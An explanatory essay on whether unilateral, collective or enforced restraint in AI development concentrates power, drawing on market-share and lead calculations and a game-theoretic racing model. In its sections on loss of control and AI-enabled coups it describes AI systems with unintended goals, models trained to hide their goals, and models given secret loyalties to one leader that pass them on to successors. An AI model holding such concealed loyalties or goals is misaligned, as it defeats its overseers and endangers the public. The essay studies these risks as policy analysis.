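# Voluntary and enforced restraint in AI development, and which concentrates power

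## The forms restraint can take and the claim in dispute

Restraint in AI development means deliberately slowing or stopping work on more capable AI systems. A company can do this alone, several companies can promise one another to do it, or governments can force it on the developers they have power over. Most people who favour restraint do so because AI systems are improving quickly and making them safe takes time. Much of the disagreement concerns power. Any body strong enough to hold back every developer would be very powerful, while a developer that holds back alone may only lose its lead to a competitor.

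### Frontier developers and computing power

A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are two examples. To produce a new system, or model, they run a learning procedure over a very large body of data on thousands of specialised chips, often for weeks or months. "Compute" is the field's term for the processing capacity this takes.

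Compute matters to restraint because outsiders can see it and withhold it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, set out the reasons in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay he wrote in his own name in March 2026. The supply of advanced chips depends on a few companies, including TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, and ASML, the Dutch firm that builds the machines chipmakers need. The data centres that house the chips require a great deal of construction and electricity. A government trying to slow AI development could therefore count chips, inspect data centres or block equipment sales. Tarun Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic before the US Senate, called access to chips and chip-making tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap with the United States.

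Algorithms are much harder to police. Researchers keep finding methods that reach the same performance with less compute, and Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months (95% interval 5 to 14). At that rate, if a leader stopped completely, a rival with a tenth of its compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith expects algorithmic progress to slow during a real pause, because fewer people would be working on it with less compute for experiments, though AI systems that do research themselves could counteract this. The technology analyst Rob Enderle told SiliconANGLE (2026) that tracking scattered computing resources and algorithmic research around the world would be far more difficult than watching nuclear facilities.

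### Why some people want to slow down

The basic argument for restraint is that it gives safety work more time. Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes each developer as having a capability frontier, meaning the most powerful systems it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, meaning the most powerful systems it could build and deploy safely. The danger comes when the frontier moves outside the range. Safety research widens the range, risk evaluation shows where the frontier sits relative to it, and restraint holds the frontier still until the range catches up. Restraint doesn't widen the range by itself, so the value of a pause depends on the work people do during it.

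The disaster he has in mind is loss of control, in which AI systems have goals their makers did not intend and are too capable for anyone to stop. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* added a reason for urgency. AI systems were doing a growing share of the work of building AI, and the company said this could lead to recursive self-improvement, where a system designs its own successor without human help. Anthropic warned that small faults in today's models could compound as models build the next ones. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, the legal scholar Nicholas Felstead (2026) cited that warning alongside a finding by the evaluation institute METR that the length of software task AI systems can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. He judged that safeguards were not keeping up.

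Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has given a reason for restraint that has less to do with the systems' goals. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, he told a podcast that developers "may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to harden itself against new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Pacing here means holding development back so that safety work can keep up, and racing means developing as fast as possible.

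Slowing down also delays whatever good the technology would do. In a rough calculation, Carlsmith notes that about 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and puts the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. The calculation generously assumes that a safe superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) would abolish both risks. A year's delay is then worthwhile if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on the weight given to people now alive and to civilisation's future. He thinks the first few years of a pause would easily meet that threshold and is less sure about later decades. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people now living, concluded that a few years was about the longest justifiable delay. Both calculations assume a pause that everyone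 obeys, with no side effects. Disagreements among people who favour restraint in principle are mostly about what happens when that assumption fails.

### What one developer can do alone

Carlsmith divides restraint by how many actors it takes. One developer can adopt what he calls "individual capability restraint", or more plainly unilateral restraint, whatever the others do. In what he calls collective restraint, several actors slow down because they interact with each other or with an outside body such as a regulator.

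A developer acting alone can "burn a lead", which means slowing down to do safety work without falling behind its nearest rival. The lead is the time the second-placed developer would need to reach the leader's present capability. If that is six months, the leader can spend up to six months on safety work and still be level with its rival at the end. The drawback is that the lead limits the time available, which may be very little when everyone is racing, some of them perhaps to build up a lead they can burn later.

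Dropping out goes further, in that a developer slows or stops even though it will fall behind. Carlsmith lists several motives. The developer may judge the risks of pressing on too high, or refuse to be the one who destroys humanity even if somebody else will do it anyway. It may hope to ease the pressure on the others a little, or want to do what it thinks everyone in its position should do. A company that drops out can still do and publish safety research, and could probably do more of it, though the systems it worked on would fall further behind the most capable ones. The developers still in the race continue to pose the danger that led it to leave.

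Neither course requires anyone else's consent, which is their great practical advantage. Felstead notes that a lone pause also raises few antitrust problems in the United States, because the relevant offence requires an agreement and a company that stops by itself has not made one.

### What takes several actors

The collective forms of restraint differ in how much they rely on force. Carlsmith places international efforts on a spectrum from "fully voluntary", where every country joins by choice, to "imposed by a single actor". The same spectrum is useful for companies.

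At the voluntary end, several developers promise each other to slow down, and no outside body can compel them. Felstead describes a scheme for such an agreement by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which testers examine frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models. Work resumes after the developer has dealt with the danger and met a safety threshold agreed in advance. Anthropic set broader conditions for a credible pause. Well-resourced developers in several countries would stop under the same terms, each would have some means to check that the others had stopped, and it would be settled in advance who rules on disputes. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* pointed out that no treaty obliged anybody to accept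 such terms, and that Anthropic was asking for a way to slow a race in which it was one of the front-runners.

Domestic law replaces voluntary promises with enforced restraint, imposed by a body that can detect and punish violations. Legislators might set one limit on the speed of development for all developers. They might also create a gatekeeper, a body whose permission others need before they may develop or release a system. Carlsmith prefers a version in which companies go on competing and keep their secrets from one another, but must each submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe) to a neutral regulator before taking the next dangerous step. The US Federal Aviation Administration plays a similar role for aircraft, which it certifies but does not build. Carlsmith is comparatively optimistic about such laws inside one country and its close allies.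 Their weakness is that they don't bind developers beyond the border.

A treaty would extend restraint across borders, and the Chemical Weapons Convention and the inspections of the International Atomic Energy Agency are precedents. Scher and colleagues have proposed a treaty that would halt further AI progress, with the United States and China both pressing other countries to join. A treaty can be both voluntary and forced, because a government may sign freely and then compel its own companies to comply. Since there is no world government to enforce it, the last resort against a state that cheats may be a cyberattack or an air strike on its data centres.

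When a dominant state coerces others into restraint, that sanction is its main instrument. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should secure the chip supply, deny it to adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority, while offering a share of the benefits to countries that joined. He was not writing mainly about safety, but Carlsmith observes that such a coalition could use the same position to enforce a slowdown on everybody else. Whoever held that position might have a decisive advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on all others and keep doing so. A state could use it to restrain its rivals while racing ahead itself.

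The last arrangement is a single project that absorbs its competitors, modelled on the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European physics laboratory. Strictly speaking, it is a way of organising development, which could go fast or slow. It comes up in debates about restraint because a project without rivals has nobody to race, and because there would be only one developer to police. It also gives the same people the power to build and the power to stop, which the aviation model was meant to keep separate.

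### The claim and its opposite

Carlsmith's main worry about how restraint could do more harm than good is that it could concentrate power, chiefly by putting AI development, or the force needed to police it, in the hands of one project or one dominant state. When a developer drops out, he writes, this "isn't so much of a concern". When a developer burns a lead, the worry is "mitigated somewhat", provided the developer does not also use its lead to enforce restraint on others. He adds that racing to obtain a lead can concentrate power even if the developer later burns it. Domestic regulation mostly avoids the problem too, since the regulator need not control any AI. He is less worried about unilateral restraint because the pressure to centralise comes most directly from the need to make everybody comply, and a developer that stops alone is not enforcing restraint on others.

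Carlsmith makes a fairly modest, comparative claim, that the costs of centralisation apply "less forcefully" to unilateral restraint. He does not say that one company stopping alone would leave the balance of power unchanged. He separately lists the danger that democratic countries cede ground to authoritarian ones, but his examples are national regulation and international agreements, and he does not mention a single company stopping. He also declines to work out the net effect of restraint on the concentration of power, since unrestrained development could concentrate power too, in companies or in governments.

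He works at Anthropic, a frontier developer with a large commercial interest in how people judge lone pauses. If that interest had influenced his view, though, one would expect him to emphasise the drawbacks of a lone pause, as his employer's own publication does.

The opposing claim is that whoever continues development takes the lead. According to Anthropic, a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without producing the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing. Channel Insider's *Anthropic Calls for AI Pause as Industry Races Ahead* quotes the company as saying that such a pause is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less" than a coordinated one. Anthropic also feared that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Felstead accepts this point and explains why the companies find it so persuasive.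 Each may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should continue. In the interview with SiliconANGLE, Enderle applied the claim to countries. He expected rival nations to ignore a pause and take the lead unless there was very strong verification that included China.

As they stand, the two claims do not contradict each other. Carlsmith's is about whether restraint concentrates power in fewer hands, and Anthropic's is about who holds the lead. They conflict only with a further premise, such as that a lead in AI can grow into a decisive advantage, which would make it matter enormously who holds it then, or that the developers willing to stop are the careful ones, which would leave the lead with someone worse. The number of developers at the frontier also matters, because if one of six drops out, five still compete for first place, but if one of two drops out, the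 other has no competitor.

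## What it means to concentrate power

"Concentrating power" has at least four meanings in the debate over restraint, and a single event can increase concentration in one sense while reducing it in another. The phrase can mean that a few developers hold most of the customers or computing power, that the leader is far ahead of everyone else, or that some body has gained a veto over what others build. In the most serious sense, it means that one actor has gained a decisive advantage and can no longer be stopped. When one of five companies drops out, market shares and leads change, but nobody gains a veto. It is harder to say whether the exit brings anyone closer to a decisive advantage.

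Power can also change hands without becoming more concentrated. If a developer with 30 percent of the market swaps market shares with one that has 25 percent, the leader changes but the market is as concentrated as before. By itself, Anthropic's objection that one developer pausing alone changes the front-runner is about such a swap. It becomes an objection about concentration only if the new front-runner ends up with a larger share or a longer lead than the old one had.

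### Market share and computing power

Economists often measure how evenly firms share a market with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of their percentage shares. Squaring gives large shares extra weight. A hundred equal firms score 100 and a monopoly scores 10,000. The table applies the index to five imaginary developers.

| What happens | Shares afterwards (percent) | Index |
|---|---|---|
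| Nothing yet | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250 |
| The leader leaves and the rest split its share in proportion to their size | 35.7, 28.6, 21.4, 14.3 | 2,755 |
| The leader leaves and the second developer takes its whole share | 55, 20, 15, 10 | 3,750 |
| The leader slows, falls to 20 percent, and the rest split the difference in proportion | 28.6, 22.9, 20, 17.1, 11.4 | 2,163 |
| A common rule (one limit on speed for everybody) preserves the shares | 30, 25, 20, 15, 10 | 2,250, plus a gatekeeper |
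| All five merge into a single project | 100 | 10,000 |

If the leader leaves this market, concentration rises by an amount that depends on where its customers and chips go. If the leader only slows down and loses some share, the market becomes more even than it was at the start. When the leader is very large, even its departure can reduce concentration. For example, if three developers hold 80, 10 and 10 percent of a market, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 6,600. If the largest leaves and the other two split the market equally, the index falls to 5,000.

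A company that stops training more capable models does not lose its share immediately, because it can keep selling its existing models and still owns its chips. Its customers would leave gradually as rivals improved, but its share of computing power might hardly fall unless it sold or rented out hardware. The figures of 2,755 and 3,750 are therefore end points that could take years to reach, and the company could interrupt the process by resuming training.

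The answer also depends on whether one counts companies or countries. Suppose the three largest developers in the example are American and the two smallest are Chinese. The United States then has 75 percent and China 25, and the index between countries is 6,250. If the largest American developer leaves and the others split its share in proportion to their own, the American total falls to 64.3 percent. The index between countries drops to 5,408, while the index between companies rises. Foreign governments may well count by country. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on Chinese military researchers' reactions to AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, which found that they consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

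### The length of the lead

Leads can be calculated the same way. Assume, again only for illustration, that the leader stops for good and all the others continue at equal speed.

If the leading developer stops work and its rivals are three and four months behind, the nearer rival takes the lead after three months. It is then one month ahead of the next active developer, so the lead has shrunk from three months to one. If the rivals are instead one and nine months behind, the nearer one takes the lead after a month and is eight months ahead of the next active developer, so the lead has grown from one month to eight.

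In both cases, the gap between second and third place replaces the gap between first and second. If the leader stops permanently, the frontier becomes less concentrated when other developers are close behind the runner-up, and more concentrated when the runner-up is far ahead of them. The leader's own lead gets most of the attention, but it affects only how long this change takes.

A temporary stop has a milder effect than a permanent one, because the old leader stays close. In the example with rivals one and nine months behind, a leader that resumes after five months is four months behind the new front-runner. Had it stopped for good, the new front-runner would lead by eight months. If it pauses for only one month, using up its lead, the two are level and the third developer is eight months behind both.

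A common rule instead makes gaps between developers last longer. If every developer has to work at half speed, the same gap in capability takes six months to close instead of three. If every developer has to stop, no gap closes. Carlsmith mentions that a regime that freezes everyone in place need not cede ground to authoritarian countries. It would also preserve the ranking on the day the freeze began, so the developers and countries at the back would have the least reason to accept it.

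A lead of a given number of months does not represent a fixed amount of capability. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, cites Davidson's forecast for the period just after AI systems take over all the work of AI research. He gives a 40 percent chance that better software alone would then produce as much progress in four months as three years do at recent rates. In that case, a four-month lead would be worth roughly the difference between ChatGPT and GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model released about three years earlier. This is one researcher's estimate for conditions nobody has yet observed, but it shows why a lead that matters little in one year could matter a great deal in another.

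### Vetoes

The common rule in the table leaves every share unchanged, and the ranking also stays the same if everyone obeys it. But the developers now need a gatekeeper's permission, and neither the Herfindahl index nor the length of the lead measures that.

How dangerous it is for a gatekeeper to have the power to allow or block AI development depends on what else it controls. Carlsmith accepts that people can worry about this power in itself, but points out that national governments already have it over most new technologies. A domestic licensing law for AI would extend it to a new industry. A gatekeeper that favours some developers is more worrying. By approving one developer and delaying its rivals, it could give that developer market share and a lead without building anything itself. Davidson and colleagues list lobbying for restrictions on competitors among the ways a front-runner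 might prolong its advantage, and note that national security could be a plausible justification. A gatekeeper that also develops AI could approve its own systems and refuse everyone else's.

Vetoes can spread power as well as concentrate it. Courts and legislatures can block presidents' decisions, and a country able to wreck another's data centres has a crude veto over that country's AI programme. A veto concentrates power when one body holds it over all the others and is not subject to one itself.

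### Decisive advantage

Nobody else can veto what an actor with a decisive advantage does. Under Patell and Guest's definition, the advantage must last indefinitely, which excludes many cases of temporary superiority. For example, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949.

They doubt that AI could confer such a position. A state seeking it over a nuclear power would have to reduce the expected damage from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. They also describe how a lead might produce such a position if a small early advantage in building capable AI compounds into a much larger one.

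Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, set out two conditions for what they call a decisive military advantage. First, AI must produce an extremely rapid or discontinuous jump in military capability. If the improvement is gradual, other states can keep roughly level by running their own projects. They can also see early where the leader is heading, and steal its work or attack its facilities before it gets there. Gradual gains also tend to spread across borders. Second, AI must undermine nuclear deterrence, since a state that can still credibly threaten nuclear retaliation can refuse the leader's demands.

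Katzke and Futerman take both conditions from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence, without claiming that either will hold. They argue that anyone who accepts the conditions should fear the race, because a sudden jump in AI capabilities would leave little time to develop methods of control, and rivals who expected it would have a motive to strike first.

If concentrating power requires a sudden jump in AI progress, when a developer stops alone matters as much as the size of the gaps between developers. If the leader stops years before AI can automate its own development, the ranking changes while developers can still catch up. If it stops just before that point, the runner-up may enter the period of fastest progress with its lead over the third developer intact, and an eight-month lead could then have consequences well beyond commercial ones. Stopping early is safer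 in this respect, though it also means stopping before the danger is obvious.

### AI-enabled coups

Davidson and colleagues are concerned that a small group, or one person, could use AI to seize control of a state, including an established democracy. That could be a catastrophe, and it takes much less power than gaining superiority over the whole world, because plotters do not have to defeat an army if they can keep most of it from intervening. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the coup in Ghana in 1981.

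People plotting to seize power need some others to cooperate, and a ruler needs many more, including soldiers, officials and ordinary workers. Their ability to refuse is a check on power. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems better than the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and strategy would weaken this check.

AI systems could be loyal to a single leader. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival power buys robots to replace its soldiers, and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. When the two conflict, some of the robots follow the head of state's illegal order. AI systems could also have secret loyalties. A chief executive could tell the systems that do a company's research to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Those models would pass it on to their successors, until models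 with that allegiance were running military equipment.

The remaining factor is exclusive access, in which only a few people can use the most powerful AI systems. This is dangerous even if the armed forces have automated nothing, because the group could use its AI to design and build weapons in secret. If the armed forces have automated, the group might hack their machines instead. It could also use its AI for political strategy and propaganda to dismantle a democracy by more traditional means.

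Restraint affects exclusive access most directly. Davidson and colleagues expect access to narrow as the number of frontier projects falls, and to narrow further inside each project. They consider a sole project much riskier than several, because no outsider would have the expertise to check its models for hidden loyalties, and the government and the military would both depend on one supplier. Inside a company, AI systems could replace the researchers who now work with the most capable models and who might object to what they saw, and executives could then keep access for themselves. The Herfindahl index does not measure concentration inside companies, so it would still be 2,250 if each of the five developers in the example answered to one person with an obedient AI workforce.

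Companies already use their models internally for months before releasing them to the public. Anthropic, for example, developed Claude 3.5 Sonnet in early 2024 and released it that June. Davidson and colleagues expect safety concerns to lengthen such delays. A developer that keeps building stronger models but withholds them on safety grounds therefore widens the gap between the models its leaders can use and those available to everyone else. If it stops building instead, the gap closes as public models catch up with its own. People may call either course cautious, but only stopping development counts as restraint in the sense used here.

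These are arguments about mechanisms, illustrated with invented scenarios. They assume AI far more capable than any that existed when the report came out in April 2025, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would try to seize power. The report cites researchers who have trained models to hide their goals, but it describes present deception as basic and easy to discover. The main reason for concern is how much damage a single successful coup could do. Its leaders might replace even their closest allies with AI and stay in power indefinitely. If their country led the world in AI, they might also come to dominate other countries.

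### Which kind of concentration threatens catastrophe

Market share is a poor guide to whether a company could seize power. A company with 60 percent of sales is still checked by a competent rival a month behind it, while a company with 20 percent of sales may face no check if its hacking tools are eight months ahead of everybody else's. A reader commenting on the LessWrong essay *The technology of liberalism* argued that the spread of offensive military potential matters more than the spread of economic output, since productive people can still be powerless. This is only a comment, but it fits the argument that safety from coups comes from different actors being able to keep one another in check.

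How evenly frontier development is spread among projects matters at the extreme, when the number of independent projects falls from two to one and the last outside auditor disappears. When there are two or more projects, it is more informative to look at the leader's advantage in capabilities useful for seizing power and at how few people inside the leading project control it. A veto is harder to classify because it can prevent one developer from getting too far ahead, but it can also help someone do so.

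Loss of control, the other catastrophe, is a danger whatever share of the market a developer holds, and it may come sooner in an evenly divided market. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) modelled competing laboratories and found that adding more of them makes each one race harder and, in the calibrated cases, raises total risk. Spreading power among many developers may therefore protect against a coup while increasing the danger from the technology itself, so someone worried about both can't simply aim for the lowest concentration index.

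### Comparing restraint with racing

Whether a form of restraint concentrates power depends on how power would be distributed without it, rather than on how power is distributed today, because developers racing without restraint would change the distribution too. Davidson and colleagues expect the number of frontier projects to shrink even if no one slows down, for three reasons. The cost of developing a frontier model is multiplying by about 2.5 each year, and few organisations can keep up. The first project to automate AI research might leave the others behind. Governments worried about terrorists or rival states might merge the existing projects into one.

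They also list reasons the number of developers might grow. Before 2020, four groups accounted for the most expensive training runs in one dataset, and after 2020 more than twenty did. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with relatively little compute. Thieves might spread the best models, and larger profits might attract new entrants. They consider these reasons weaker overall. Part of the disagreement goes away when the frontier is considered separately from what lies just behind it, because better algorithms make it cheaper to be second or third even as being first gets more expensive.

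Suppose no developer in the illustrative market shows restraint, and rising costs drive out the two smallest. If the remaining three split the vacant share in proportion to their own, the index rises from 2,250 to 3,422. That is higher than the 2,755 that results when only the leader stops, but the same costs would remain after the leader left. If they then drove out the two smallest developers as well, two would remain and the index would be 5,062. The leader's stopping alone therefore leaves the market less concentrated only if the customers and chips it gives up keep the two smallest developers in business.

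A stop can also leave the leading developer with a smaller or larger lead than racing on would have. In Davidson's fast forecast, each month of lead is worth nine months of ordinary progress once AI research is automated. If the leader in the example stops before then and its rivals are three and four months behind, the new leader is one month ahead, a lead worth nine months of ordinary progress. Racing on would have given the original leader a lead worth about 27 months. If the rivals are instead one and nine months behind, racing on gives the original leader a lead worth nine months, while a stop puts the new leader eight months ahead. That is twice the four months the forecast covers, and worth at least three years of progress if the forecast holds.

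Racing also concentrates power inside whichever state wins. Katzke and Futerman point out that a system able to overwhelm foreign militaries would give the people controlling it, perhaps one company or part of the security establishment, a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. A race forces them to work quickly and in secret, leaving little time for the public or the legislature to set rules for its use. Advocates of racing often say they want to protect democracy from authoritarian rivals, but this danger would remain even if their side won.

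Slowing AI development might help limit the concentration of power. Carlsmith suggests that restraint could give societies more time to adapt their checks and balances, and that a government with no fear of misaligned AI might still take part, to stop a rival from trying to gain military supremacy.

How the forms of restraint rank depends on which concentration of power one fears. In the example, a lone stop raises the index to 2,755 or more but creates no gatekeeper, so it may suit someone who distrusts governments more than companies. Someone more afraid of a runaway company might prefer a common rule, which keeps the index at 2,250 but creates a gatekeeper. Merging the developers scores worst on evenness and removes every outside competitor, so its supporters have to show either that racing would have led to a worse outcome or that the project's own overseers could replace the check its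 rivals provided.

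## What rivals do when one developer stops

The earlier examples of market shares and leads assumed that when one developer stops, the others continue at the same speed, but they may change speed. Having one less competitor gives them a reason to slow down, but it also makes it easier to come first, which is a reason to speed up. Gan's model of competing developers quantifies both reactions. Its numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates for any real company, but the reasoning behind them explains why one developer stopping alone might barely affect its rivals.

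### The race in the model

Gan models a takeoff period that begins when AI systems can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Three developers start out equal. Each has its own stock of compute, which doubles every six months, and decides once, at the beginning, what share to spend on capability research, which makes models stronger. Safety research always gets 5 percent and customers get the rest. If all three spend half their compute on capability research, the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI. Gan took these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts of AI progress.

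Spending less on research delays the finish, though by less than one might expect, because a slow developer reaches each later stage with more chips. With Gan's settings, the formula for the finishing month T at a research share x comes to:

2^(T/12) = 1 + 1.83 × √(0.5 ÷ x)

At a share of 50 percent, the right-hand side is 2.83 and T is 18 months. Halving the share to 25 percent delays the finish only to month 22. At 5 percent the developer finishes in month 33, and at 0.06 percent in month 69.

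Part of the danger builds up with every month that a capable system is in use. The rest comes with each step up in capability, because nobody knows the properties of a stronger model before training it. Knowledge from safety research reduces both, and a year of research at the normal rate cuts the later danger to about 36 percent of what it would otherwise have been. A slower developer is therefore exposed for longer but better prepared at each stage. In Gan's main settings the preparation matters far more, partly because three quarters of the danger at full speed falls in the last three months. If safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the exposure, and no developer in the model would want to slow down.

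A catastrophe in any one developer's systems ruins all three. If there is none, each keeps the ordinary value of its business, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth three times as much. Finishing early improves the chance of winning. A developer's chance is

e^(−0.075 × T) ÷ (the sum of the same term for all three developers)

so each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 percent of the time instead of a third. Only the gaps between finishing dates count. If everybody finishes a month later, the odds stay the same.

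### Why a month's delay costs a racing developer so much

Gan uses these pieces to derive a hurdle, the reduction in danger that would persuade a developer to accept one more month of delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard. When the risk is small, 1 percent of cumulative hazard is about one percentage point of catastrophe probability.

If a common rule slows all three developers together, each still has a one-third chance of the prize and loses only by getting the money later. Gan puts that loss at 0.25 percent for each month of delay, or 3 percent a year, so an extra month is worth taking if it removes at least 0.25 percent of hazard.

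A developer loses more by pausing for a month alone than it would if every developer paused. The delay in its revenue costs it 0.25 percent of its expected earnings, and its lower odds of winning cost another 2.5 percent, for a total of 2.75 percent. Pausing alone also reduces the hazard less. The developer's own systems account for a third of the industry's hazard, so a month that would remove 8.3 percent of the hazard if everyone paused removes only about 2.75 percent if it pauses alone. A racing developer will therefore pause only if a month's pause by the whole industry would remove at least 8.3 percent of the hazard, which is 33 times what the common rule requires.

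That figure is partly built in, because Gan set the effect of a head start on the odds so that the racing developers would settle at 50 percent research, as in the scenario he borrowed. The calculation still shows that impatience and the sharing of danger are not enough to explain such a fast race. Together they account for a hurdle of 0.75 percent, and the contest for the prize must account for the other 7.5 percentage points.

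When Gan removes the contest and changes nothing else in the model, the developers cut research to 0.33 percent and the probability of catastrophe falls to 12 percent. Measured this way, the contest explains 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and a common rule. If he first makes each developer count all the danger it creates and then removes the contest, the contest's share drops to 39 percent. The contest and the developers' failure to count all the danger multiply each other's effects, so there is no single correct way to divide the difference between them.

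The hurdles also depend on how dangerous AI is. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent, a racing developer's hurdle is 1.7 percent a month, about seven times the 0.25 percent under the common rule. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5 to 10 percent, although he expects such figures to be lower than a probability that assumes a full-speed takeoff. If the probability is below about 12 percent, his model cannot reproduce a race at 50 percent research, because the developers would want to go faster even without the contest.

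### One developer all but stops

Gan then holds one developer at a lower research share and lets the other two choose their best response. In the most drastic case, the developer cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, which would be best for all three under a common rule. Its rivals cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, whereas the same cut by all three would lower it to 6 percent. One developer's cut achieves 27 percent of the improvement that the common rule would. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, sets no limit on speed, so it is no substitute for such a rule.

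Most of the improvement comes from removing the stopped developer's own systems, which carried a third of the danger. Gan's hazard formula implies that the risk would have fallen to about 61 percent even if the other two had kept racing at 50 percent. Their slowing accounts for only about four of the 18 points. They slow down so little because each still has a competitor to beat and now has nearly an even chance of the prize, and a further month of head start is worth only slightly less to it than before. By the same formulas, a rival's hurdle falls from 8.3 to about 7.6 percent a month.

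In the table, the research shares and catastrophe probabilities are Gan's. He doesn't report how the chances of winning the prize change, so those and the finishing months are calculated from his formulas for finishing dates and odds, rounded to whole numbers.

| Restrained developer's research share | Each rival's research share | Finishing month (restrained / rivals) | Chance of the prize (restrained / each rival) | Catastrophe, lone restraint | Catastrophe, common rule |
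|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no restraint) | 50% | 18 / 18 | 33% / 33% | 75% | 75% |
| 10% | 46% | 28 / 18 | 19% / 40% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 33 / 19 | 14% / 43% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 69 / 20 | 1% / 49% | 57% | 6% |

Under a common rule all three finish together, so each keeps a one-third chance at every research share in the table.

A developer that almost stops has covered less than 2 percent of the distance between the two milestones when its rivals finish in month 20. A developer that still spends 5 percent of its compute on research loses more than half its chance of winning, and the probability of catastrophe falls by only ten percentage points.

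### Where the lost odds go

Carlsmith's claim that power is less likely to become concentrated when a developer drops out fits this result fairly well. The stopped developer loses 32 points, which its two rivals split equally, so neither gains a lead over the other. Nobody gains a veto. If one treats the chances of winning as market shares, the Herfindahl index rises from 3,333 to about 4,900, close to the 5,000 of a market split equally between two firms. A common rule would keep the index at 3,333 but would need a gatekeeper to enforce it.

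Anthropic's point that a lone pause changes the front-runner also holds in Gan's model, where the developer that stops goes from level with its rivals to 49 months behind them. This matters a great deal to that developer but much less to everyone else, because the model's developers are identical and it makes no difference to the public which of them wins.

The even split between the rivals follows from the same assumption. If one of the two remaining developers were eight months ahead, Gan's formula would give them chances of about 65 and 35 percent, a clear advantage but far from control of the industry. That modest effect suits an ordinary market, where customers can later switch to a better product, but not a race for a decisive advantage, where the first to finish always wins and even a week's lead would be enough. The model can therefore support Carlsmith on commercial leadership, but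 a lone stop might still help one rival gain power that nobody could take back.

The even split also requires at least two rivals. In a race between two developers, each begins with a 50 percent chance of winning. If one nearly stopped and the other kept its pace, the second developer's chance would rise to about 96 percent by Gan's formula. But the second developer would probably slow down and lose some of that advantage, because its hurdle would drop from 5 percent a month to about 1 once it was so likely to win. A stop by one of two developers may therefore reduce the danger considerably while leaving the other almost certain to lead.

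### When rivals speed up

A small cut by one developer can make the others go faster, depending on how much an extra month of head start is worth to them. That month is worth little to a developer with almost no chance of winning, because its odds barely move, and little to one that is almost sure to win, because it has hardly anything left to gain. It is worth most somewhere in between. If the prize is three times the value of the ordinary business, the peak is at a chance of exactly one third, which is where three evenly matched developers start. A slight cut by one of them therefore leaves the others' speed unchanged, while a deep cut pushes the others' chances well past the peak, so they slow down.

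Under Gan's general condition, when one of N developers in a level race slows a little, its rivals slow too if the prize is worth more than N × (N − 2) times the business that each developer keeps anyway. If the prize is worth less than that, they speed up. The multiple is 0 for two developers, so a single rival always slows. It is 3 for three developers, 8 for four and 15 for five.

A cautious developer is therefore more likely to make its rivals speed up when the industry is crowded or the prize is modest. If the prize were worth only as much as the ordinary business, a small cut by one of three developers would bring the others closer to the point where an extra month counts most, and they would race harder. With four developers and Gan's original prize, the condition also implies that rivals would speed up, but in his calculations they already use every chip not reserved for safety on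 research, so they can't go any faster.

Nobody has measured the prize in this sense. Gan assumed its size, and his data can't determine it, because a large prize that depends weakly on speed produces the same race as a smaller one that depends on it strongly. It is therefore uncertain whether rivals would speed up or slow down after a small cut. The effect of a deep cut is easier to predict with his numbers, since rivals slow down in all three cases he calculated, though they still keep well over half their original research share.

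### Fewer developers, less danger

In the model, developers race less when there are fewer of them. With two developers, each spends 11 percent of its compute on research, they finish in about 28 months, and the risk of catastrophe is 53 percent. With three, as in the main scenario, each spends 50 percent and the risk is 75 percent. With four or five, each spends the maximum of 95 percent, they finish in less than 15 months, and the risk is 81 percent. The hurdle for one more month of delay rises from 5 percent with two developers to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Each added developer is another rival whose prize the others can take, and each developer then accounts for a smaller share of the danger that its speed adds to.

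When a developer leaves the race, fewer competitors are left to win it, but they have less reason to hurry.

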